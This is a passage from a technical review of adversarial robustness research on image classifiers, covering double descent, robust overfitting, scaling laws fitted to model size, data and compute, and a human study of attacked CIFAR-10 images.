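A small regression problem shows how adding parameters can first increase error and then reduce it. The true value is 0 everywhere, but noise gives the two training points, at x = 1 and x = 1.1, the values 0.1 and −0.1. A constant has one parameter and predicts 0 everywhere. A straight line has two, just enough to pass through both points, but its slope is so steep that it predicts −1.9 at x = 2. Adding an adjustable bump at each training point brings the total to four parameters, and many settings then fit both points exactly. The setting with the smallest weights, which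 gradient descent finds if it starts from zero, uses the bumps to fit nearly all the noise and is off by less than 0.01 at x = 2.

Rice and colleagues looked for this pattern by training 28-layer WideResNets of many widths. Robust error at the end of training fell as width increased, rose to a peak near a widening factor of 5, and then fell again. The peak occurred at widths well below those needed to fit all the perturbed training images, so the usual account does not explain its position. Robust error at the best checkpoint had no peak and kept falling up to the largest network they could run.

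| Network | Parameters | Robust error, best checkpoint | Robust error, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36M | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| WRN-28-20 | about 146M | 41.8% | 48.8% |

A researcher who tested only fully trained networks could therefore find error rising with width up to width 5, a rise that early stopping would have removed. Beyond that peak, the researcher would overestimate the benefit of size. Going from width 10 to 20 lowers error by 2.6 points at the end of training but by 1.4 points at the best checkpoint, or 0.7 points per doubling of parameters.

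Longer training and greater width both help a network fit its training set. Nakkiran and colleagues combined them in a single measure, effective model complexity, and found double descent over training time as well as model size. Rice and colleagues, however, found that training to the end made networks of every width less robust, while extra width made them more robust. The regression example suggests a possible reason. Training a given network for longer makes it fit more of the noise, while extra parameters also give it smoother ways to fit that noise.

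Rice and colleagues may also have stopped training too soon to see robust error fall a second time. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, kept the learning rate fixed and trained far longer than usual. The robust error of WRN-28-5 rose as expected, then began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network's error fell and then rose, and a small network's error only fell.

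### Why width 20 helped in one experiment and width 10 hurt in another

Wu and colleagues found that, with plain adversarial training, a network of width 10 was slightly less robust than one of width 5. Rice and colleagues used the same dataset, ε and training objective, but their networks kept improving up to width 20.

| | Rice and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 28 layers | 34 layers |
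| Training length | 200 epochs | 100 epochs |
| Learning rate | divided by 10 after epochs 100 and 150 | halved every epoch after the 75th |
| Test attack | 10-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
| Robust accuracy, width 5 | not stated | 50.87% |
| Robust accuracy, width 10 | 56.8% | 50.12% |
| Robust accuracy, width 20 | 58.2% | not tested |

At width 10, the two recipes differ by 6.7 points, far more than any effect of width in either experiment. The number of attack steps cannot explain this gap, because Rice and colleagues' network kept 57.7% accuracy under a 20-step attack. The learning rate is a likelier cause. Halving it every epoch cuts it to about a thousandth in ten epochs, so Wu and colleagues' networks soon almost stopped changing. Rice and colleagues tried several gradual schedules on a ResNet-18, and the best checkpoint from each was worse than the best from a single sharp cut.

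Wu and colleagues' result for width 10 is much closer to Rice and colleagues' score at the end of training, 48.6%, than to their best score. Some of the loss at width 10 may therefore come from overfitting that a different schedule or stopping point would have prevented. Raising λ to 2 improved Wu and colleagues' result to 55.78%, while Rice and colleagues scored slightly higher with λ = 1. The evidence that width is harmful is weaker if either change can remove the loss, but nobody has run both recipes on the same set of widths.

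Increasing the width to 20 is not a good use of parameters. A WRN-34-20 trained with early stopping scores 53.42% under AutoAttack, while Wu and colleagues got 54.73% from a narrower WRN-34-10 by adjusting λ.

### Label noise created by the attack

Double descent is strongest when some training labels are wrong. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports that, in ordinary training, double descent over training time was absent when fewer than 2.5% of labels were random and strong in wide networks when 10% were. To explain why double descent also appears in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which has few wrong labels, Dong and colleagues propose that adversarial training itself creates wrong labels.

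A perturbed photograph of a cat may look slightly more like a dog, but adversarial training still labels it "cat" with full certainty. Suppose that "cat" is the right answer for only 90% of images that look like the perturbed one. Labelling them all "cat" is then equivalent to mislabelling 10% of them. Because the attack perturbs every training image, even a small shift adds up to a lot of noise. Dong and colleagues prove a lower limit on it:

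$$\text{label noise} \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

The data quality q is the average true probability of the assigned label on clean images. L is the Lipschitz constant of that probability, and σ_m and σ_M are its smallest and largest curvatures near the images. N is the number of images, and the limit holds with probability 1 − δ. For small ε, the formula gives more noise for larger perturbations and less for clearer images.

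The proof requires the probability of the correct label to curve upwards in every direction around each image. That is impossible where this probability is at a peak, as it may well be for a clear photograph. Dong and colleagues' experiments are more convincing. They perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, with ε = 16/255, and trained a network on them in the ordinary way. The network overfitted. They found no overfitting when they trained on images with much larger random noise, which does not push images towards another class. In adversarial training, overfitting faded when they reduced ε or kept only the images that a group of other networks classified most confidently. Replacing the fixed labels with an adversarially trained network's predicted probabilities also reduced it.

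*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports worse overfitting at ε = 8/255 than at 2/255, but attributes it to the features that networks learn for each class. The dependence on ε therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Smoother activation functions

In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla et al. (2021) trained ResNet-18 with several activation functions (the functions applied at each unit) and found that overfitting also depends on this choice. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, while SiLU, which multiplies its input x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), bends gently there. Singla et al. measured curvature by the largest second derivative, which is 0.5 for SiLU.

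| Dataset | Activation | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images, end | Robust accuracy, test images, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | SiLU | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | ReLU | 79.87% | 18.81% | 25.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | SiLU | 37.81% | 24.29% | 25.82% |

SiLU nearly eliminated robust overfitting but did not raise the best test accuracy on either dataset. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 33 points to 7 by fitting the training images less well. Preventing overfitting keeps a network from losing what it has learned, but doesn't by itself let it learn more from the same images.

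Switching from ReLU to SiLU also removed double descent in width. As fully trained WideResNets widened, their robust error rose and then fell again with ReLU, but only fell with SiLU. A SiLU network with a widening factor of 4 matched a ReLU network with a factor of 15, which has roughly fourteen times as many parameters. At the largest widths, the two activation functions gave about the same error. The choice of activation function can therefore change how much size appears to help fully trained networks, and whether error temporarily rises as they grow.

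### Why robust learning needs more images

Schmidt and colleagues gave a statistical reason why robustness takes more data. In their model, each image is a list of d numbers, and the two classes have opposite averages with random noise around them. One training image can be enough to classify new images with at most 1% error. Resisting an attacker who can change every number by up to ε requires a training set that grows in proportion to ε²√d, apart from a logarithmic factor.

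Consider an example with d = 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 image, where each class average consists of +1s and −1s and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.7. A classifier can use a single training image as its weights. Each weight is then a true +1 or −1 plus noise, but the noise mostly cancels out over 3,072 numbers, so the classifier is almost always right. An attacker's changes do not cancel, because the attacker can shift every number by up to ε in the direction that hurts. This lowers the average score by ε times the total size of the weights. With one training image, the weights have an average size of about 3.1, and ε = 0.5 is enough to fool the classifier on nearly every image. Averaging 14 training images cuts the noise in each weight to about 1 and the average size to about 1.2, and the same attack almost always fails.

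The lower limit on the number of images applies to every learning method, so in this model no number of parameters can make up for missing data. But the limit doesn't apply when nearly all of an image's pixel values are at one of two extremes, as in MNIST. A network can then round them to undo the perturbation, and one image is again enough. This may be why MNIST was so much easier than CIFAR-10.

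*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a harder case. Each image has several strong features with values of +1 or −1, and each combination of values has its own arbitrary label. A weak feature also reveals the label, but an attacker can erase it. A learner that relies on the weak feature is always right on clean images, but under attack it must guess unless it has seen the combination in training. With ten strong features there are 1,024 combinations, and 512 random training images cover only about 39% of them. Guessing on the rest gives a robust accuracy of about 70%. Each additional strong feature doubles the number of images needed for the same coverage.

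Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, leaving only 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on what remained still classified 85% of test images correctly, but a robust network classified only 9% correctly, no better than chance. Ordinary networks can therefore use faint patterns that robust networks cannot.

### Changing the number of training images

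Prach and Lampert then measured how much data matters. They used networks in which no layer can enlarge a change in its input, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If the correct class leads by more than √2 times ε, no perturbation of total length ε or less can change the label. The resulting certified robust accuracy is a guaranteed minimum against any attack within this limit. They set ε to 36/255, which limits the total length of the perturbation, not the change to each pixel.

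In one study, researchers trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, increasing the number of epochs as the subset shrank so that every network had the same amount of training. Each doubling of the images added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy, which reached 62% with the full training set. Results on CIFAR-100 and MNIST fitted the same S-shaped curve, with little gain from the first images on CIFAR-100 and little room for improvement on MNIST. Training longer on the same images helped much less, and the benefit flattened out.

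Lack of capacity did not limit these networks. Without augmentation, one fully connected network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even for perturbations of length 1, seven times the usual limit, but did far worse on test images. Prach and Lampert note that this shows only that the network was large enough for the data it had. When they added up to a million generated images without enlarging their networks, the gains eventually faded. At 5 points per doubling of the training data, a million extra images would have raised accuracy from 62% to about 84%. The best published network of this kind, which other researchers designed and trained with that many generated images, reached 78.1%. The lower quality of generated images may explain part of the shortfall.

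In theory, more training data can also worsen a robustly trained classifier's results on clean inputs. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) proved this in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* for a simple two-class model when ε is close to the difference between the classes. Their result does not concern robust accuracy, but it is a reason to check both clean and robust accuracy when adding data.

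### Does the threshold size rise with the data?

These results suggest that the model size at which robust accuracy stops rising may increase with the number of distinct training images. If so, a large network trained on a small dataset would learn little that a smaller one could not, and adding distinct images would make its extra capacity useful.

Testing this requires varying both model size and the amount of training data, which few experiments have done. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data but published only the best result for each amount. The remaining comparisons on photographs give conflicting results.

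| Experiment | Change in size | Gain in robust accuracy, less data | Gain in robust accuracy, more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 with and without 500,000 extra images | WRN-28-10 to WRN-46-20 | 2.4 points | 2.7 points |
| Wang and colleagues, ImageNet with and without ImageNet-21K | ViT-L to ViT-H | 0.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Rice and colleagues, CIFAR-10 with and without 500,000 extra images | ResNet-18 to a WideResNet | about 3.5 points | 1.7 points |

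Wang and colleagues' result is the strongest support, but it rests on one pair of networks, and the runs with more data also trained for longer. In Gowal and colleagues' sweep, the gain from size grew by only 0.3 points. Variation between runs would typically produce a larger difference, about half a point, because comparing two gains involves four networks. The last row suggests the opposite, although the wide network with extra data came from a different group, whose training may have differed in other respects.

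Studies of simpler models give some support to the idea that training data limits what larger models gain. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) concludes that no single ratio of parameters to training examples is best for every amount of data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on synthetic data could overfit and still become more robust, but only if they had enough training examples. Two groups, Debenedetti and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues, also varied model size and the amount of data together in experiments on photographs, and fitted curves to the results.

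A decisive experiment would train networks of perhaps six sizes on 50,000, 500,000 and 5 million distinct real images. The total number of training steps would stay the same, to separate the effect of more varied data from that of longer training. The robustness weight, learning rate and stopping point would be tuned for every combination of network size and dataset, and each combination would need about ten runs to detect a difference as small as Gowal and colleagues' 0.3 points. If data limits larger models, robust accuracy should level off at a larger network size as the dataset grows. If it levelled off at the same size with 5 million images as with 50,000, the hypothesis would be wrong, even if more data made every network more robust. Another explanation would also be needed if robust accuracy still fell beyond a certain size, at the best checkpoint after tuning, and that size did not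 increase with more data.

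## Scaling laws fitted to model size, data and compute

Debenedetti et al. and Bartoldson et al. each trained more than 200 networks on CIFAR-10, varying network size and the amount of data, and fitted scaling laws to the results. These formulas relate accuracy or loss to size, data or compute, and researchers use them to estimate results at untried budgets. Both groups concluded that scale alone will not make a classifier robust, but for different reasons. Neither group's formula can show whether extra parameters eventually do harm.

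### How researchers fit a scaling law

The usual formula for size alone is

$$L(N) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}$$

where N is the number of parameters. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and E is the loss that remains however large the network becomes. The researcher trains networks of several sizes, measures their losses, and looks for the values of E, A and α that bring the curve closest to the measurements.

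Suppose networks with 1, 10 and 100 million parameters have losses of 1.00, 0.80 and 0.68. The first tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.12, which is 0.6 times as much. If this ratio holds for every further tenfold increase, the remaining gains add up to 0.18, and the loss approaches a limit, E, of 0.50. The exponent α is 0.22, because 10^−0.22 is 0.6. If the third loss had been 0.69, a difference that could easily arise between two training runs, the second gain would be 0.55 times the first and E would be 0.56. An error of 0.01 in one measurement therefore moves the estimated limit by almost 0.06, because the limit lies far beyond the data.

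*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) divides fitting a scaling law into three choices: the formula, a fitting loss that scores how far the curve lies from the measurements, and an algorithm that searches for the constants that minimize this loss. Bartoldson and colleagues used a fitting loss that limits the influence of outlying runs. They also started their main search from 3,125 combinations of constants, because a search from a single starting point can end in a poor fit.

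### Accuracy and total compute

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks in four sizes, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16. They used between one and ten attack steps, plain adversarial training or TRADES, 100 or 400 epochs, and either CIFAR-10 alone or CIFAR-10 with a million synthetic images. The most expensive runs took about a hundred times as much compute as the cheapest. They divided this range into 19 bins, kept the network with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each bin, and fitted a power law to the winners:

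$$\text{robust accuracy} \propto \text{compute}^{\,0.01}$$

The curve accounts for about three quarters of the variation between bins (R² = 0.76). Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which raises 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use and carbon emissions rise almost in proportion to compute, so that 1.4-point gain takes about nine times the electricity. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% would take about 5 million times the compute.

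Because the exponent is rounded to 0.01, its true value could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, and the gain from ten times the compute anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 points. The networks trained with the most compute may also have underperformed. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published WRN-70-16 with an accuracy of 63.58%, but theirs reached only 59.92%, slightly below their best network at 60.14%. They checked their code and settings but did not find the cause. If the runs with the most compute had matched the published figure, accuracy would have risen roughly twice as much over the hundredfold range.

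The power law also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because a run can use more compute through longer training or more attack steps as well as through more parameters. To separate these factors, Debenedetti and colleagues trained a model built from decision trees to predict a network's robust accuracy from its settings. The best predictors were synthetic data, the choice of training loss and the number of parameters. Without synthetic images, networks of the same size varied widely in robust accuracy depending on the training loss and on whether the final weights were a running average. Adding synthetic images made these choices matter less and size matter more. This fits the idea that a large network needs more distinct images before its extra capacity is useful, although they tested only one addition, of a million synthetic images.

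### A formula for size, data and image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues covered a much wider range. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and each network saw almost every image only once. The learning rate and batch size depended on dataset size but not on network size.

The images came from diffusion models and related generators, which turn random noise into a picture in a series of steps. Bartoldson and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and 0 means the statistics match. Seven combinations of generator and step count gave FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65. One generator's FID fell from 35.54 with five steps to 1.82 with twenty.

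Their main formula, for synthetic images with an FID of 0, is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where D is the number of training images. A larger network reduces the first term, more images reduce the second, and neither reduces E. The fitted constants are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. L is the TRADES loss at λ = 5, measured on test images under 40-step PGD, so it combines clean and robust performance. Bartoldson and colleagues convert it to robust accuracy with a straight line fitted to their own networks:

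$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

Two further constants adjust B and E for image quality. At an FID of 1.65, the best available, E rises to 0.56 and B falls to 7.5. Poorer images therefore leave a higher minimum loss, and generating more of them reduces the loss by less. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the constants to four of the image sets, then used the formula to accurately predict losses on two others.

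This formula fitted badly when they included the worst images, so they also tried one in which poor quality limits the benefit of additional images. With its published constants, the quality limit becomes as important as the number of images at about 0.3 million images for an FID of 35.54, 28 million for 6.79 and more than a billion for 1.65. The first and last of these figures fall outside the range of dataset sizes tested, but they show why adding images worked well for recent record networks and would have helped much less with an early generator.

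### Deriving the compute-optimal size

A network with more parameters takes more compute per image, so a fixed budget has to be divided between size and data. The total is close to

$$C = kND, \qquad k = 7{,}822$$

where C is measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations on numbers. Language-model researchers use the same formula with k = 6. Most of the difference comes from the way a convolutional network reuses its weights. A filter in the first stage of a WideResNet works at 1,024 positions in the image, one in the second at 256 and one in the third at 64. Weighted by the number of parameters in each stage, the average is about 146 positions, with a multiplication and an addition at each. One pass through the network therefore takes about 290 operations per parameter. A training step costs as much as 27 such passes, 21 for the ten-step attack and 6 for updating the weights, compared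 with 3 for a step of ordinary training. Multiplying 290 by 27 gives about 7,800. This value of k holds only for the standard layout, since a network with a smaller last stage does more work per parameter.

To find the best size for a budget C, replace D in the loss formula with C/(kN):

$$L(N) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + B\left(\frac{kN}{C}\right)^{\beta} + E$$

The first term falls as N grows, and the second rises because fewer images fit into the budget. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero:

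$$-\alpha A N^{-\alpha-1} + \beta B \left(\frac{k}{C}\right)^{\beta} N^{\beta-1} = 0$$

Solving for N gives the compute-optimal size:

$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}} \left(\frac{C}{k}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

The best number of images grows as the compute budget C to the power α/(α+β). Because α and β are nearly equal, the exponents for model size and data are both close to a half. Bartoldson and colleagues report 0.48 for size and 0.52 for data, so a budget ten times larger should be spent on training a network with about 3.0 times the parameters on about 3.3 times the images.

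When training images are poor, more of any extra compute should go to model size. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated the exponents without a formula for the loss, by finding which of their networks had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They got 0.73 for size and 0.27 for data with the worst images, which had an FID of 35.54, and 0.56 and 0.43 with images that had an FID of 1.76. With the worst images, ten times the compute is therefore best used on a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many images, because more images of that quality add little.

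The table below applies the main formula to images with an FID of 1.65. The budget is 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, enough to train a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters on 100 million images. The accuracies are for 40-step PGD, not AutoAttack.

| Parameters | Images within the budget | Robust accuracy, same budget | Robust accuracy, 100 million images each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1,335 million | 70.3% | 66.7% |
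| 79 million | 338 million | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| 267 million | 100 million | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| 1,000 million | 27 million | 69.2% | 72.1% |

With training compute fixed, accuracy peaks at about 93 million parameters and then falls, whereas it keeps rising when networks of different sizes train on the same images. The peak is shallow, as accuracy at fixed compute varies by only 2 points across the table's fiftyfold range of network sizes. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a network half the compute-optimal size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss. There is good reason to accept this extra training if the network will be run many times, because the smaller network needs half as much compute to classify each image.

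### A smaller network with more images

Bartoldson and colleagues tested this prediction against the previous record, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters and an AutoAttack accuracy of 70.69%. All their methods for estimating the best size indicated that this network was too large for the compute used to train it. With about the same compute, they trained a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters, which reached 71.59%. Its clean accuracy was almost the same, at 93.11% compared with 93.25%. Another of their networks matched the old record's robust accuracy with 20% less compute.

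The two networks differed in more than size. RobustBench lists 300 million synthetic images for the smaller network and 50 million for the larger, and some of the additional images came from newer generators. The smaller network was also 12 layers deeper. The formula gives a gain of about 0.4 points for the change in size and number of images, but the observed gain was 0.9. The remaining half a point could come from better images or depth, or from chance, since each figure is based on a single network.

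The WRN-82-8 also lies outside the range of the fit. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their two formulas without the networks that had fewer than 100 million parameters and were trained on more than 10 million good images, because the smallest of these had higher losses than the formula gave. They report that including these runs changes the constants only slightly. With the alternative constants, the best size for the budget in the table moves from 93 to 88 million parameters, so the recommendation doesn't depend on the omission. But the formula probably underestimates the loss of the 20-million-parameter network in the first row.

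They increased both size and data for their most robust network, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters. It was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, and reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, nearly seven times the budget in the table, and the network improved on the WRN-82-8 by 2.1 points.

That is equivalent to about 2.5 points for ten times the compute, compared with 1.4 in the power law that Debenedetti and colleagues fitted. A likely reason is that Debenedetti and colleagues spent extra compute on at most about a million distinct images, while Bartoldson and colleagues spent much of theirs on new ones. Differences in the training recipe may also have contributed, especially since Debenedetti and colleagues could not reproduce the best earlier result.

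### The predicted ceiling and the cost of approaching it

With unlimited parameters and perfect synthetic images, L falls to E, which is 0.48. The conversion line then gives a robust accuracy of 89.8%, matching the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues report. With the best images they had, E is 0.56 and the same calculation gives about 84%. Better generators would also help on an ordinary budget. According to the formula, perfect images would raise the best accuracy for the budget in the table from 71.2% to 75.4%, a larger gain than ten times the compute would give with the existing images.

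Gains shrink toward the plateau. At the compute-optimal size, the loss above E scales as compute to the power −0.117, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 24% of that remaining loss. Starting from the budget in the table, at the same image quality, the first tenfold increase adds about 3.0 points, the second 2.3 and the third 1.7.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would also classify about 90% of the attacked images correctly, and that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs to match them, even with unlimited perfect images. That is about 700 million times the compute of their record network, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best GPUs available in 2024. According to the formula, the best network for this budget would have nearly 3 trillion parameters, train on about 45 trillion images, and still be about a point below the plateau.

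These figures extend the fit far beyond its data. The largest network in the fit had 316 million parameters, about one nine-thousandth of the size needed. The lowest losses in the fit were around 0.73, so the accuracy line has to hold down to 0.48. It must fail at some point, because it gives more than 100% accuracy for any loss below 0.34.

The three extrapolation methods also disagree at large compute budgets. For images with an FID of 1.76 and a budget of 10²⁵ FLOPs, they predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, which correspond to robust accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79% on the conversion line. The highest accuracy comes from a power law with no minimum loss, and its loss of 0.50 is below the minimum in both other formulas. For perfect images, the formula with a quality limit has E = 0.52 and a plateau at about 87%. The plateau is therefore uncertain by at least a few points. There is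 stronger evidence that further gains take much more compute, because this also appears within the range of the experiments.

No network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has done better since 2024. The defended networks that Bunzel surveyed all date from 2018 to 2024. On CIFAR-100, a WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images set the current RobustBench record of 42.66% in 2023. Researchers may have moved to other problems, so this lack of improvement is only weak evidence of a limit.

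### A formula that cannot represent a reversal

In Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, the number of images D affects only the second term. If D is fixed, that term and E are constant, and only A/N^α changes with model size. It falls with every added parameter, so the predicted loss can flatten but never rise. The same is true of their formula with a quality limit, which has the same size term.

Fitting this formula would produce a falling curve even if very large networks became less robust on a fixed dataset. The only sign of the reversal would be losses above the curve at the largest sizes. Bartoldson and colleagues instead report losses above the curve for small networks trained on many images, which is evidence against a large reversal within their range. But they trained on at least 5 million images and almost never repeated one, which left little chance for robust overfitting. They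 used at most 63 parameters per image, whereas a WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 alone has about 730 and sees each image up to 200 times.

The threshold size in this work is therefore a result of the fixed compute budget. The WRN-70-16 did worse than a network less than a third of its size because the smaller network could train on more images for the same compute. In the last column of the table, where both sizes train on 100 million images, the larger network leads by 1.6 points. The smaller network is still the better choice on a fixed budget, but the result gives no reason to think that the extra parameters themselves did harm.

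### Formulas with an overfitting term

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, criticise the standard formula for the same reason and add a term that grows with size. Their formula is

$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}$$

L₀ is the loss of a network that has learned nothing, such as ln 10 for ten classes. The fraction h/(1+h) keeps the loss between E and L₀, where h is the sum of three terms: a/N^α for too little capacity, b/T^β for too little training, and cN^γ/D^δ for overfitting. D is the number of distinct training examples, and T is the total number of examples the network sees, including repeats.

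With unlimited training, the training part vanishes. The capacity part then falls with size while the overfitting part rises, so the loss is lowest at

$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{\alpha a}{\gamma c}\,D^{\delta}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\gamma}}$$

Past this size the loss rises, even with unlimited compute. The threshold size increases with the number of distinct examples. If δ equals α + γ, for example, doubling the data doubles the threshold size. In effect, the formula expresses the hypothesis that data limits the useful size of a network.

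Bryant and Liu tested the formula on ordinary training with four kinds of network. Fully connected networks trained on all 60,000 MNIST images had the lowest loss at around 250,000 parameters, and the best size was smaller with fewer images. Across nine sets of experiments, including five that other groups had run on language models, they fitted several formulas to part of the results and predicted the rest. Their own formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests. One of the two exceptions was predicting MNIST losses for larger datasets than those in the fit, a weakness in a formula meant to describe how the best size depends on data. *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025) also shows slight rises in loss for large networks, but only with training sets of a few hundred examples.

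It is less clear whether adversarial training produces such a rise. Bryant and Liu use the lowest loss that each network reaches during training, so early stopping would not remove the rise they describe. In Rice and colleagues' experiment, robust error at the best checkpoint kept falling as networks grew, up to the largest, which had about 146 million parameters. If the new formula applies to their training method, its threshold must lie above that size. Bryant and Liu also measure loss, whereas Rice and colleagues measure error, and a network's loss can rise while its accuracy stays the same or improves.

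*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible formula whose curve can also turn upwards. Its overfitting term matters only when networks train on the same data more than once. The formula can also include training settings such as the learning rate, which works badly when it is very low or very high. Adding the robustness weight λ in the same way would help with adversarial training. Wu and colleagues found that the best λ rises with width, so if a fit ignores λ, harm from an unsuitable weight could look like harm from the number of parameters. Neither of these 2026 papers fits its formula to adversarially trained image classifiers.

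### Other datasets and architectures

Bartoldson and colleagues studied only WideResNets on CIFAR-10, and they suggest testing whether size and data should also grow together for vision transformers on ImageNet. No published test of this seems to cover enough model sizes and amounts of data to fit a formula. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) comes closer than most, with adversarial training on 1, 20 and 50 million synthetic images for CIFAR-10 and 4 million for ImageNet, but it aims to improve the training method and fits no scaling law. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits a curve to model size, but it uses existing models that differ in many other ways and tests them mostly on random or natural changes to images.

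The nearest recent test on another architecture is Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reanalysed results for adversarially trained text classifiers from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). The classifiers were based on Pythia, a family of language models, and ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Canale measured how much adversarial training each size needed to bring the attack success rate below 10%. As the parameter count N grew, the number of training examples needed fell in proportion to N^−0.42, but the compute needed rose in proportion to N^0.60 (95% interval for the exponent, 0.42 to 0.78).

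A model ten times larger therefore needed about 38% as many adversarial examples but four times the compute, because each example took more compute to process. The smaller models reached the target with less compute, much as the WRN-82-8 did better than the WRN-70-16. The larger models learned faster per example, which agrees with the falling size term in Bartoldson and colleagues' formula. Canale points out that the training recipe varied with size, so the exponents may partly reflect the recipe. A fixed target also cannot reveal a plateau or a reversal, because it measures only the examples and compute needed to reach one level of robustness, not how much further each model could go.

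## Human studies of the images that defeat the best models

Part of the plateau may come from the robustness test, which keeps an image's original label even if the attack changes what the image shows. If an attack makes a photograph of a horse look like a dog, a network that answers "dog" is marked wrong even though it has described the picture accurately. Bartoldson and colleagues call an image invalid if it no longer matches its label, and they looked for such images to find out why their scaling law levels off near 90%.

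### What three people and GPT-4 saw

Under AutoAttack, the research team's best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three team members labelled the attacked versions of these images, choosing one of the ten classes for each and marking their confidence as low or high. They then labelled the original photographs in the same way. GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images, also judged the attacked versions.

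On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their accuracy was about 25% lower than on the originals. GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would be right about all 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly under attack. Adding the 1,675 that the average person got right gives 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46%.

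An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave its original label, whatever their confidence, or if one judge gave it with high confidence. A single hesitant match was not enough, because it could have been a lucky guess. By this rule, 1,902 of the images were valid and 727 were invalid.

About 39% of the invalid images were "deceptive", meaning that the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs to these images. The rest were "ambiguous", with no clearly visible object.

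| Test images counted | Network's robust accuracy | Estimated human accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% | 16.8 points |
| The 9,273 left after removing invalid images | 79.49% | 96.46% | 17.0 points |

Removing the invalid images raises both scores by about 6 points, so the network remains as far behind people as before.

### How far to trust the 90% figure

There were only three judges, and all of them belonged to the team whose explanation they were testing. They also knew that the images had been attacked, which may have affected their guesses. With more judges and the same rule, the number of invalid images could fall but not rise, because each extra judge might confidently give the correct answer.

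The published scores also imply that one of the three people gave the original label, without confidence, on about 300 of the 727 invalid images. If all three had guessed at random, this would have happened on about 180, so some images that are invalid under the rule probably still showed traces of the right object.

The attack caused only some of the human errors. The network's clean accuracy is 93.68%, so it misclassified about 632 of the 2,629 images without any attack. AutoAttack's standard program leaves such images unchanged, so the judges may have seen the originals. People mislabelled roughly 300 to 400 of the 2,629 original photographs and about 950 of the attacked versions. The attack therefore added about 550 to 650 errors, or around 6 of the 9.5 points by which estimated human accuracy falls short of 100%.

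Some CIFAR-10 photographs are hard for people to recognise, and a few have the wrong label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) identifies both kinds using CIFAR-10H, a collection of human labels for the test set, and estimates a limit on robustness from how much people disagree. But human accuracy is not a strict upper limit for networks, because an image that is hard for people need not be hard for a network. The best ordinary classifier labels 99.5% of the unmodified test images correctly, and these three people would have scored lower even if they had made no mistakes on the other 7,371.

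Nobody checked the assumption that people would label those 7,371 images correctly. If people mislabelled 2% of them, the estimate would fall by 1.5 points, to about 89%.

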